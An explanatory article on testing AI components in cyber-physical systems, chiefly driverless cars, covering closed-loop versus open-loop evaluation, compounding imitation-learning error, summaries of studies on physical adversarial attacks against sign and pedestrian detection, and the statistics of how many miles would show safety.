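# Testing AI in cyber-physical systems and the limits of what tests can show

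## What is an AI-enabled cyber-physical system, and how is it tested?

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and act on a physical process, and the process in turn changes what the computers sense next. Examples include driverless cars, power grids, water treatment plants and insulin pumps. PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report from the council of scientists that advises the US president, defines the term more broadly, as any physical system that relies on computing for sensing, control or communication. That definition covers all of the country's critical infrastructure.

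A cyber-physical system is AI-enabled when engineers have trained at least one of its parts on data instead of writing out that part's rules. The trained part, called the AI component, may be a neural network that recognises obstacles or chooses how hard to brake. Engineers test these systems heavily before release, but they disagree about how much they can conclude from the results, because a car can behave badly even when its neural network performs well on its own.

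### The loop and its parts

In a car that brakes automatically for a pedestrian at a crossing, the sensor is a camera that turns light into a grid of numbers many times a second. The AI component is a neural network that draws a box around anything in the grid it classes as a pedestrian. Planning software uses the box and the car's speed to work out a path that ends before the crossing. A controller converts the path into a brake command, and the actuator, here the brake hardware, presses the pads against the discs. The physical process is the car moving on its tyres over a road that may be wet. Braking slows the car and tips its nose down, which tilts the camera, so the next image differs from the one the camera would have taken if the car had not braked.

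Many such systems also have a network. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems' resilience, describes cars sharing sensor data with each other and roadside computers planning paths for them. Steering and braking must stay on the car because they need responses within milliseconds. The car also needs its own dependable perception system, since a wireless link may be slow or unavailable.

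A computer works in steps and a car does not. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues (2024), in a submission to a US government inquiry, put this at the root of the subject: the physical half of the system runs in continuous time and the digital half in discrete time. The effect shows up in the ordinary formula for stopping distance,

d = vτ + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the second term comes to about 12 metres. Each tenth of a second of delay adds another 1.4 metres. The accuracy of the neural network appears nowhere in the formula, but it enters through τ. If the camera takes twenty images a second and the network misses the pedestrian in three of them before finding the pedestrian in the fourth, the car has travelled two metres further. Singh,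 Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, accordingly treat timing as a safety property. In what engineers call a hard real-time system, a single missed deadline counts as a failure even if the answer was right.

Tests differ in whether they include this feedback. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the network a fixed sequence of recorded images and score its answers, and a late answer has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the network's output moves the real or simulated car, and the car's new position determines what the camera records next. Missing three frames out of a thousand barely lowers an open-loop score, but the effect in a closed-loop test depends heavily on which three were missed.

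Engineers check a conventional component against a functional specification they have written. For an AI component that learns from data, the training examples are the specification, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Existing methods of mathematical proof cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large vision networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, which is one reason its limits matter more in these systems than in older control systems.

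### Operating limits, fallback and three kinds of trouble

The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists environment, geography, time of day and road characteristics among the possible restrictions. For example, a car's domain might be motorways in daylight and dry weather. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, part of a guide to assuring autonomous systems, says a developer has to show that the car drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

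The response at that point, called the fallback, is to pull over, stop, or ask a person to take control. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, an entry in a European taxonomy, notes that a system able to do all the driving within its domain may still be unable to handle every fallback. So a good driving record is weak evidence about the fallback, which the car may hardly ever have used. Detecting the edge of the domain is also hard. The National Academies point out that if the car relies on its camera and a learned classifier to detect fog, the fog detector will itself make errors.

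Safety, security and resilience are easy to confuse. Safety means that the system does not expose people to unreasonable risk of harm, though the law leaves "unreasonable" largely open to interpretation. California's new rules for driverless cars use the phrase "unreasonable risk" without defining it, as the law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Security is protection against deliberate interference with the system. Resilience is the ability to maintain or restore essential functions when parts fail or are attacked. In PCAST's example, if a water plant's digital controls or internet link fail, backup sensors or manual valves should still keep clean water flowing to homes.

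A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a car stops wherever it is each time it loses its data link. Nobody has hacked it, and it may hit no one, but it has stopped providing transport and may be blocking the road. Bagchi and colleagues add that resilience is a property of the whole system, including its users, and that one badly designed interaction between working parts can reduce it.

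### The ladder of tests

Engineers usually begin testing where mistakes have minor consequences and progress towards public roads. Singh and colleagues list six stages and describe each by the simplifying assumption it drops. Vehicle regulators treat test-track testing as a separate stage, but Singh and colleagues do not.

In a recorded-data test, engineers run the neural network over stored images and count the pedestrians it finds. The images, labels and scoring rule stay fixed, so the test is cheap and easy to repeat. The car never moves, so the test cannot reveal anything that arises from the car's interaction with its surroundings.

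In **software simulation**, the system's actions affect what it senses next. When the simulated car brakes, the program draws the next image from the car's new position. Engineers can replay the same crossing thousands of times with different light, speeds and clothing, but the model of the world stays fixed, so the tyres always grip the way the programmer specified. Software-in-the-loop testing is a stricter version that runs the car's production code instead of a simplified stand-in. It exposes faults in how the modules pass messages to one another, but it does not reproduce delays from the real processor, such as the slowdown when a chip overheats.

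In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the actual on-board computer, and perhaps the actual brake controller, exchanges signals with a simulator that runs in real time. Unlike software-only simulation, this setup can reveal missed deadlines and faulty interfaces. Its failures can also injure someone, so the rig needs emergency stops. The road and the car's motion are still simulated, so if the model of the car is poor, the test provides poor evidence about stopping even though the controller is real.

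On a **test track**, the whole car drives on real tarmac under real light, but the situations are still fixed in advance. Engineers decide, for example, that a dummy will step out, from where and how fast, and little happens that they did not plan.

In a **supervised field trial**, the car drives in public traffic with a trained person always ready to take over. California issues a specific permit for this, and the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* makes having a test driver present a condition of the permit. This supervision limits the evidence because when the driver takes over, the trial ends at the most informative moment, and engineers have to estimate what the car would have done next.

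In **deployment**, the supervisor leaves the car and the company monitors the data. This is the first evidence about the system in its real setting, but the company gets it only after the public has taken on the risk. Singh and colleagues also warn that staff may tire of alerts and that companies may monitor problems without fixing them.

In Singh and colleagues' account, "ladder" is a slightly misleading word because later stages are no better than earlier ones. Each stage relaxes a different assumption, so none can replace another. A simulator, for example, can run as many situations as computing time allows, compared with a few dozen on a track, but it has to model the tyres. They recommend that engineers report each result with its environment, assumptions, scenarios, measurements and uncertainty. A result in that form "supports, but does not by itself prove" a claim about deployment.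 They also treat a claim as only as strong as its weakest relevant part. Photorealistic graphics in the simulator do not strengthen a claim about stopping distance if the tyre model is bad.

Regulators have built parts of this sequence into law. California requires companies to test with a driver, then without one, before they offer commercial service. Covington reports that light vehicles must complete at least 100,000 miles before driverless commercial deployment, and heavy vehicles at least a million. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate their systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and then to keep monitoring and reporting after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

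### Two claims about what tests leave out

Critics of this regime argue that empirical tests cannot capture the whole system, because its behaviour comes from too many interactions among software, machinery, people and surroundings to test. They also argue that securing the digital layer (the software, accounts and network) does not make a connected physical system resilient. PCAST (2023) gave the reasoning behind both claims when it set up its working group on the subject. It said that tight coupling between physical and digital parts makes systems brittle, so minor disruptions can have wide and unpredictable effects. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) likewise names complexity as one of two main reasons resilient digital systems are hard to build.

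Each claim has a strong and a weak reading, and much of the disagreement comes from people who argue for one and defend the other. The strong reading is that no amount of testing, however well designed, could justify putting such a system into use. The weak reading is that testing alone is not enough and developers need further support, such as a proof, a run-time monitor that can overrule the AI component, or a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

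The best support for the strong reading in the engineering literature is probably a National Academies finding about novelty. A car on open roads will meet objects that were not in its training data, and it needs some way to notice them. Engineers can hold back a set of unusual objects and measure how many the system flags. The resulting error rate is valid only if those objects resemble the surprises still to come, which nobody can check before deployment. More test objects of the same kind would not remove this limit. But observation after release is also empirical, and a small, closely watched deployment could expose some of the surprises that the test objects didn't cover. The limit also matters less where surprises are rare. The National Academies contrast the self-driving car with industrial robots and warehouse machines, whose surroundings can be reasonably predictable. Someone who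 holds the strong reading has to explain why testing could never be enough for those machines.

The weak reading is already close to official policy. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the group drafting the UN rules said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. Tests remain compulsory under those rules, but their results are only part of the argument that a system is safe. PCAST also takes the weak reading on digital security, calling defences that only keep attackers out "still essential" but "no longer sufficient".

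### What changes when AI replaces a conventional controller

Engineers have tested complicated conventional control systems for decades, which raises the question of whether AI makes testing any harder. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compared two versions of eight systems, including a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a wind turbine and a chemical reactor. One version of each system used a conventional controller, which either corrects errors by a fixed formula or predicts the system's behavior a short way ahead and picks the best command. The other used a neural network that had learned by trial and error. All sixteen versions were diagrams in Simulink, a program in which engineers build control systems from connected blocks, so Yusuf and Gaaloul could count the parts.

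The AI version was larger in six of the eight systems. In the cruise control, the number of core blocks, which do the main work, rose from 142 to 211, while in the lane-keeping system it fell from 219 to 86. Yusuf and Gaaloul report average increases of 25.7% for core blocks and 20.5% for connections, but the averages in their table (116.5 blocks against 141.5, and 274 connections against 312) give about 21% and 14%. Block counts are a rough measure of complexity because they cover the wiring around a neural network but not the learned weights inside it.

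The second experiment, which bears more directly on testing, used three of the systems, with eight requirements between them, such as a limit on the turbine's speed. A standard search program looked for inputs that would make each simulated system break a requirement. It found violations of seven of the eight requirements in the conventional versions and five in the AI versions (a table in the same paper lists eight and six). In the steam condenser, finding a violation took 0.2 seconds on average in the conventional model and about 74 seconds in the AI ones.

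Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that standard testing works less well on AI controllers. They may be right, in which case a test that finds no violations is weaker evidence that an AI controller meets its requirements. But the search would also have found less if the AI controllers broke fewer requirements, and broke them more rarely. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent way of knowing which requirements each controller violates, and the experiment used only one search tool.

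## Why can every component pass its tests and the whole still fail?

A component-level test checks one part against its own requirement, on inputs that the testers supply. A car built entirely from parts that passed can still hit a pedestrian for several different reasons, some of which involve no mistake by the AI. Engineers can prevent some of these failures at the design stage, but others appear only when the whole loop runs.

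### Delays that add up

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second squared, needs v²/2a, or 25 metres, to stop once the brakes reach full force. Suppose its perception system must report an obstacle within 0.3 seconds, its internal data network must deliver the message within 0.2 seconds, and its brakes must reach full force within 0.3 seconds. If each part only just meets its limit, together they take 0.8 seconds. The car covers 16 metres at full speed in that time, so it needs 41 metres in all to stop. If an obstacle comes into view at 40 metres, the car hits it at about 4 metres per second.

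Every test result in this example is correct, but the limits are incompatible. With 40 metres of view and 25 metres of braking, the whole chain has 0.75 seconds to respond. Engineers who start from that figure and divide it among the parts can prevent the collision without running a closed-loop test. But the figure holds only for the road they assumed. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 40 metres and leaves no time for delay. Testing the camera would never reveal this, because the camera's speed does not depend on the tyres.

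The time each part takes also varies. If each usually takes half its limit, the car usually stops within 33 metres and hits the obstacle only when all three parts come close to their limits together. That would be very rare if the delays were unrelated, but more likely if they had a common cause, such as an overheated processor that slows both the perception software and the messages it sends.

### Errors that come together

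Timing also matters for the neural network's mistakes, but an open-loop score usually doesn't reflect which frames they occur in. Suppose the camera takes 20 images a second and the network misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. One miss does little harm because the car also has a tracker, software that remembers an object from frame to frame and drops it only after several misses in a row, say six, or 0.3 seconds.

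If misses are independent, the chance of missing all six frames in a given run of six is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. Even with a pedestrian always in view, the car could drive for more than a thousand years before the tracker dropped one.

Now suppose that low sun shines into the lens for 36 seconds in an hour of driving, and that the network misses every frame during the glare and none at any other time. It still misses 1% of the frames, 720 out of 72,000. But the chance that six consecutive frames picked at random all fall within the glare is nearly 1%, about ten billion times the earlier figure. In those 36 seconds the car travels 720 metres without detecting any pedestrians, and if it slows down it may stay in the glare for longer.

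Real errors fall somewhere between these two extremes. Engineers can see the clustering in recorded data if they report the longest run of misses or score the glare frames separately, so the problem here comes more from averaging than from open-loop testing. They still can't score glare that nobody filmed. A second camera facing the same way would not help much, since the sun would blind both.

### Errors that change the next input

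Some errors cannot show up in tests on recordings, however carefully engineers score the results. Suppose a network is trained to steer by copying a human driver. Its training images mostly show the lane from near the centre, because the human kept the car there. If the network steers slightly too far right, the next image shows the lane from off-centre. The network was trained on fewer such images, so its next error is likely to be larger. Errors cannot build up this way in an open-loop test, because the next recorded image was taken from near the centre, where the human had steered the car.

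Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let H be the number of decisions in a drive, and ε the chance that the network departs from the expert's action in a situation the expert would have met. If errors had no effect on later inputs, the expected number of wrong decisions would be εH. Ross and Bagnell showed that the bound on the network's extra cost grows with the square of H instead. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The network makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it never recovers, and all of the remaining H − t + 1 decisions go wrong. Multiplying the two and adding up over every t gives

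Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1) ≤ εH(H + 1)/2.

If a driving system makes 20 decisions a second, a ten-second drive has 200 decisions (H = 200). If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the open-loop count is 0.02 wrong decisions on average, and the worst-case closed-loop count is about 2. Doubling the drive to twenty seconds doubles the open-loop count to 0.04 and quadruples the worst-case closed-loop count to about 8.

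The formula gives an upper bound, and many systems stay far below it because feedback can correct errors. When a car drifts right, the lane markings shift in the image, and a network that has learned to respond to that shift will steer back. So a lot depends on how the network behaves when the car is slightly off course, and on whether the physical process leaves room to recover from mistakes.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that a network copying an expert can fail even in a system where any disturbance dies away quickly by itself. They proved that when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, the network's errors in operation can be exponentially larger, as H grows, than its errors on the expert's recordings. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and a learner that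 cannot tell from its recordings which system it is in. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both systems but would copy the expert badly. Any smooth, predictable policy that copies the expert well will make one of the systems unstable. When they simulated a system of this kind, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any of the trained networks did.

These cases are deliberately hard, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to reduce the error. Networks that commit to several actions at a time did better, as did diffusion policies, which choose among possible actions partly at random. Plain copying also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. They also cite work by Foster and colleagues in which a longer horizon may do no harm when the choices are discrete, like words in a sentence. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that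 if the physical process is itself unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in the error. A low error on recorded driving therefore does not by itself limit the error on the road. A tester also has to know how varied the recordings were and how stable the machine is.

### Scores that measure something other than harm

Open-loop tests of driving systems have often used displacement error, the distance between the path the network planned and the path a human driver took. A plan that leaves the car one metre further back in its lane scores the same as one that puts it one metre to the side, into a cyclist. If the human passed a parked van on the left, a plan to wait behind it scores badly even though waiting is safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this penalty on valid alternatives among the reasons open-loop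 and closed-loop scores disagree. Another reason is that recorded traffic does not react to the test car, so a driver who would have braked to avoid it keeps going.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an extreme case from Li and colleagues, who gave a small network only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or the traffic. The network matched the best open-loop scores on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, presumably because most recorded driving continues much as it was a moment earlier. Its displacement error gave no sign that it was unfit to drive a car.

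### Offline and online tests compared

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) ran open-loop and closed-loop tests, which they call "offline" and "online", on the same networks to see how often the results disagreed. The networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, were publicly available and turn camera images into steering angles. They generated 50 random scenarios in a commercial driving simulator, with bends, other vehicles and weather that included rain, snow and fog.

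In the offline test, the simulator's autopilot drove each scenario and the networks predicted a steering angle for every image from that drive. A network passed if its average error was under 2.5 degrees. In the online test, the network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. Autumn passed 26 of the 50 scenarios offline and 4 online, while Chauffeur passed 26 offline and 9 online. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree in every frame, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres off-centre.

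No scenario failed offline and passed online. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that offline testing is more optimistic than online testing. But the networks completed only 13 successful online drives between them, and only in those 13 could offline testing have raised a false alarm. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, repeated the comparison with a third network and found the same one-sided pattern.

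Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, suspected that the scoring was at fault. Averaging over a whole drive dilutes a few seconds of bad steering with much more good steering. The autopilot and the network also took different paths, so the offline test used images the network would never have seen on its own drive. Stocco and colleagues trained the same two network designs to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre printed track and a simulated copy of it. For each network in each setting, they compared 18 normal drives with 18 drives that they made fail by corrupting the camera images, for example with artificial fog. They scored only the three seconds before the car left the track, and took the correct steering angle from the most similar image in their recordings of human driving.

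| Experiment | Part of the drive scored | Network | Failures the offline score missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ul Haq and colleagues, simulator | Whole drive | Autumn | 22 of 46 | 0 of 4 |
| | | Chauffeur | 17 of 41 | 0 of 9 |
| Stocco and colleagues, simulator | Last 3 seconds | Autumn | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| | | Chauffeur | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Stocco and colleagues, physical car | Last 3 seconds | Autumn | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
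| | | Chauffeur | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Stocco and colleagues, simulator | Whole drive | Autumn | 11 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| | | Chauffeur | 9 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The disagreement almost vanished, and it came back when they returned to whole-drive averages, so the scoring accounts for much of the original result. The experiment shows that the failures were detectable in the network's individual predictions, which is useful for diagnosis. It does not show that someone with only a set of recordings could have predicted the failures, because the three-second window depends on knowing where the car left the track, and the images inside it came from the network's own drive. Engineers can obtain both only by running the online test first. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than Stocco and colleagues make when they take it as strong support for offline testing.

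In one false alarm on the physical car, the human had corrected the steering after a bend and the network had gone straight on. In another, the network turned harder than the human did. The car stayed on the track both times, so the errors measured offline were differences in driving style.

Autumn and Chauffeur come from a 2016 competition and only steer. Newer systems plan a whole path through traffic, and their developers can use better open-loop metrics. Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results for 15 of these systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM, which is open-loop, checks a single four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road, near misses, comfort and progress, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Bench2Drive is closed-loop and has 220 short routes in a simulator where the traffic reacts.

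Displacement error was a poor guide to closed-loop scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison of seven systems. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and score, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better scores, but the figures in its table give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from no relationship.

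NAVSIM's combined score tracked the closed-loop score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight systems with complete data. Some systems still ranked differently on the two. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and came third overall on NAVSIM, but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its cautious driving, since the closed-loop benchmark can penalise slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because they mostly used a version of the benchmark that counts slow driving separately and allows more time.

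The closed-loop score, too, measures more than harm. In the stricter version of Bench2Drive, hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.5, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow-driving penalties therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting one pedestrian does. This makes it less surprising that NAVSIM's progress score predicted closed-loop results well (0.83) and its collision score predicted them poorly (0.45). The collision scores also varied little, with all eight systems scoring between 97.8 and 99.5.

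Open-loop scores may be more useful inside one company than these comparisons suggest. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, in which closed-loop failures fell in a regular way as open-loop error fell, but only among networks with the same basic design. The two 2026 surveys recommend using both kinds of test. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats even the newer open-loop scores as proxy evidence, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that no open-loop test can measure how well a system recovers from its own mistakes.

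### Component errors that the car absorbs

Component tests can also be too pessimistic. Security researchers have designed stickers that stop a neural network from detecting a stop sign, and they have usually judged them by the share of camera frames in which the sign goes undetected. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether the car would run the sign. They printed stop signs with the stickers from earlier attacks, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four well-known detectors missed them. They then used those failure rates in a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes, and drove it towards the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

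The attacks succeeded in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the detector, but the car stopped properly every time. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to brake, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, which was enough for the tracker to keep track of it. The 71% figure also overstates the most successful attack, because it is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five furthest bands the detector could not find a clean stop sign either.

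Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole car, concentrating on the distances at which a missed sign would matter. For one detector at 35 mph, the share of frames with a missed sign rose from 41% to 62%, while the share of runs in which the car failed to stop rose from 0% to 100%. It would be hard to predict such a large change in the car's behavior from the moderate change in the detector's score alone.

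The simulation probably made the car look safer than it would be on the road, because it dropped detections at random, frame by frame, and treated the misses within each distance band as independent. Real misses caused by a sticker probably cluster, and a cluster of misses makes a tracker drop the object. The experiment's braking and tracker settings also favoured the car. With gentler braking and the tracker setting from Baidu's Apollo driving software, which drops an object after six straight misses, one of the original attacks made the car drive through the stop sign in 20% of runs. With the settings from another system, Autoware, it did so in 50%. The car did worse with pedestrians than with stop signs. An existing attack printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, before any redesign of the attack.

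Tests on real cars support the result of the stop-sign simulation. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the simulation study, tested sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. One of the two successful combinations used an attack that had worked less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so the published scores were no guide to which attacks to worry about.

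A likely reason is that these cars remember a detected sign until they have driven past it. To hide the sign, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack works in 90% of them independently, it hides the sign throughout only 12% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. Over the same 20 moments, an attack that works at only 10% of them would succeed 88% of the time. Because of this one design choice, the component's score can greatly overstate the risk of attacks that hide signs and greatly understate the risk of attacks that make false ones appear.

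### When component evidence carries over

Defenders of testing can reply that engineers have known this for decades. Engineers run integration tests, in which they join the parts and test the result, because they expect parts to behave differently once joined. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, set out the reasoning behind this practice. Evidence from each level of assembly carries over to the next, so testers need to examine only what the new level adds. This works only if a component's behaviour in its own test reliably predicts its behaviour inside the system, and engineers can trace any departure to the way they joined the parts. They must also be able to work out the system's behaviour from its parts' behaviour and their specified interactions.

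Richard and colleagues wrote about military command systems made of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and use tools. They leave out older kinds of machine learning, but their conditions also help explain the examples above. The braking delays satisfy both conditions. Brakes that take 0.3 seconds on a test bench take 0.3 seconds in the car, and delays add up, so the component tests provided all the evidence needed to calculate the total. The steering network fails the first condition because its own driving determines which images it receives. The glare example fails the second if the test reports only an average, because the tracker responds to runs of misses. A fuller report on the component would fix that problem.

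Mathematically proving a component's properties doesn't guarantee that the whole system will work either. A collision-avoidance network for aircraft met its component properties but still failed in closed loop, where its outputs affect its later inputs. When many vehicles share a road, they also interact in ways that no test of a single car includes.

The conditions are harder to meet when the parts are AI agents. Engineers can test conventional parts against a fixed interface specification, but the interface between two agents is whatever text the first one generates and however the second one interprets it. Richard and colleagues describe a case in which separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Each plan is valid on its own, but the plans assume different timetables, so the fault exists only when they are combined.

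Ordinary software can fail in a similar way. Suppose a car's perception system reports where a pedestrian was when the camera took the image, and the planner treats this as where the pedestrian is now. Both meet their own specifications. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the planner overestimates its distance to the pedestrian by 6 metres. An integration test at full speed would catch this. At walking pace the error would be less than half a metre, and engineers might well overlook it.

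Integration testing is the right answer, but it can reveal failures only in the combinations engineers try. Richard and colleagues note that the number of tests grows exponentially with each added agent. Results also vary from run to run, and they cite a finding that seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported improvements smaller than this variation. They suggest running the assembled system on representative scenarios, changing how the parts are connected, and comparing the results with what the component scores predicted. The difference is an estimate of the effect of the assembly itself. They based this advice on a review of 240 documented testing practices and did not test it on a system in service. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Beyond Component Testing*, which maps 262 papers on AI agents and related systems. They regard unit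 and integration tests as still necessary, but also want evidence about whole sequences of behaviour.

Richard and colleagues also favour re-examining the system-level evidence whenever someone changes a part, even if the new part has passed its own tests. Suppose the braking car's engineers have corrected their limits so that the delays add up to exactly 0.75 seconds, and the car stops just short of an obstacle first seen at 40 metres. A supplier then offers a camera that detects more pedestrians but takes 0.05 seconds longer to process each image. The new camera would score higher than the old one in any open-loop test of accuracy, but the extra delay would make the car hit the obstacle again.

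## How much real-world testing would be enough?

After engineers have driven an assembled car in traffic without trouble, they must decide how far it has to go without trouble to justify claiming that serious failures are rare. They can calculate this distance statistically. It is too long for any developer to cover before release if the claim is about deaths, but much shorter if the claim is about injuries, and at least one company has already driven that far.

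### The failure-free formula

Let λ be the car's true failure rate per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − λ. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. Testers want a bad car to have little chance of getting through by luck. If α is the largest chance they will accept, they set e^(−λn) = α and solve for n:

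n = −ln(α)/λ.

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so a car has to drive about three million miles without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in a million miles. The 95% means that a car with a failure rate at or above that limit would complete the drive without a failure at most 5% of the time, not that the car is safe with 95% probability.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the death rate per mile, λ, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the required distance, n, is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

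Many good cars would fail this test. A car twice as safe as the average driver would be involved in 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, and it would have only a 22% chance of getting through with none. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also worked out the distances for tests that allow some failures:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
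|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on humans, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The smaller the improvement, the more driving it takes to prove. For a 5% reduction in deaths, the 11 billion miles become 215 billion. If a car caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles could be enough to show that it was better. The test would allow no more than two deaths, and the car would pass about 87% of the time.

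The human benchmark also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022. At that rate, the required failure-free distance drops to about 224 million miles, solely because the human death rate rose.

### Before approval and after it

In a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, Derek Jones called the resulting test times, which reach 400 years for the 8.8 billion miles, "just silly". He asked why anyone would assume a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover that distance in 14 years.

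Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to be allowed into mass use, which is a different question from whether a car already in mass use has turned out to be safe. Aviation regulators know from past records that most large airliners have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type, they have to decide whether it will do as well or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

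Both are right. A large fleet can collect the miles needed, but a company can run such a fleet only after someone has allowed it to put 100,000 unproven cars on the road.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some requirements are too strict to test in a reasonable time, even with a large fleet. Regulators have required certain equipment on civil aircraft to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the same formula, testing for this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. Ten thousand units running in parallel would still need 34 years. The classic work on this problem concerned conventional software, but the arithmetic is the same for programs learned from data.

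Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement may not spare engineers the long test. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, tried this approach in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to under 0.001 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure chance of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

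Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours, and engineers could support that figure by testing each version separately for a reasonable time.

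The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Otherwise, the same three versions could give a chance of system failure anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour, depending on how often they fail on the same inputs. Engineers can measure that only by watching for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably find no joint failures, and the engineers might then assume independence and claim the system is several hundred times more reliable than it is.

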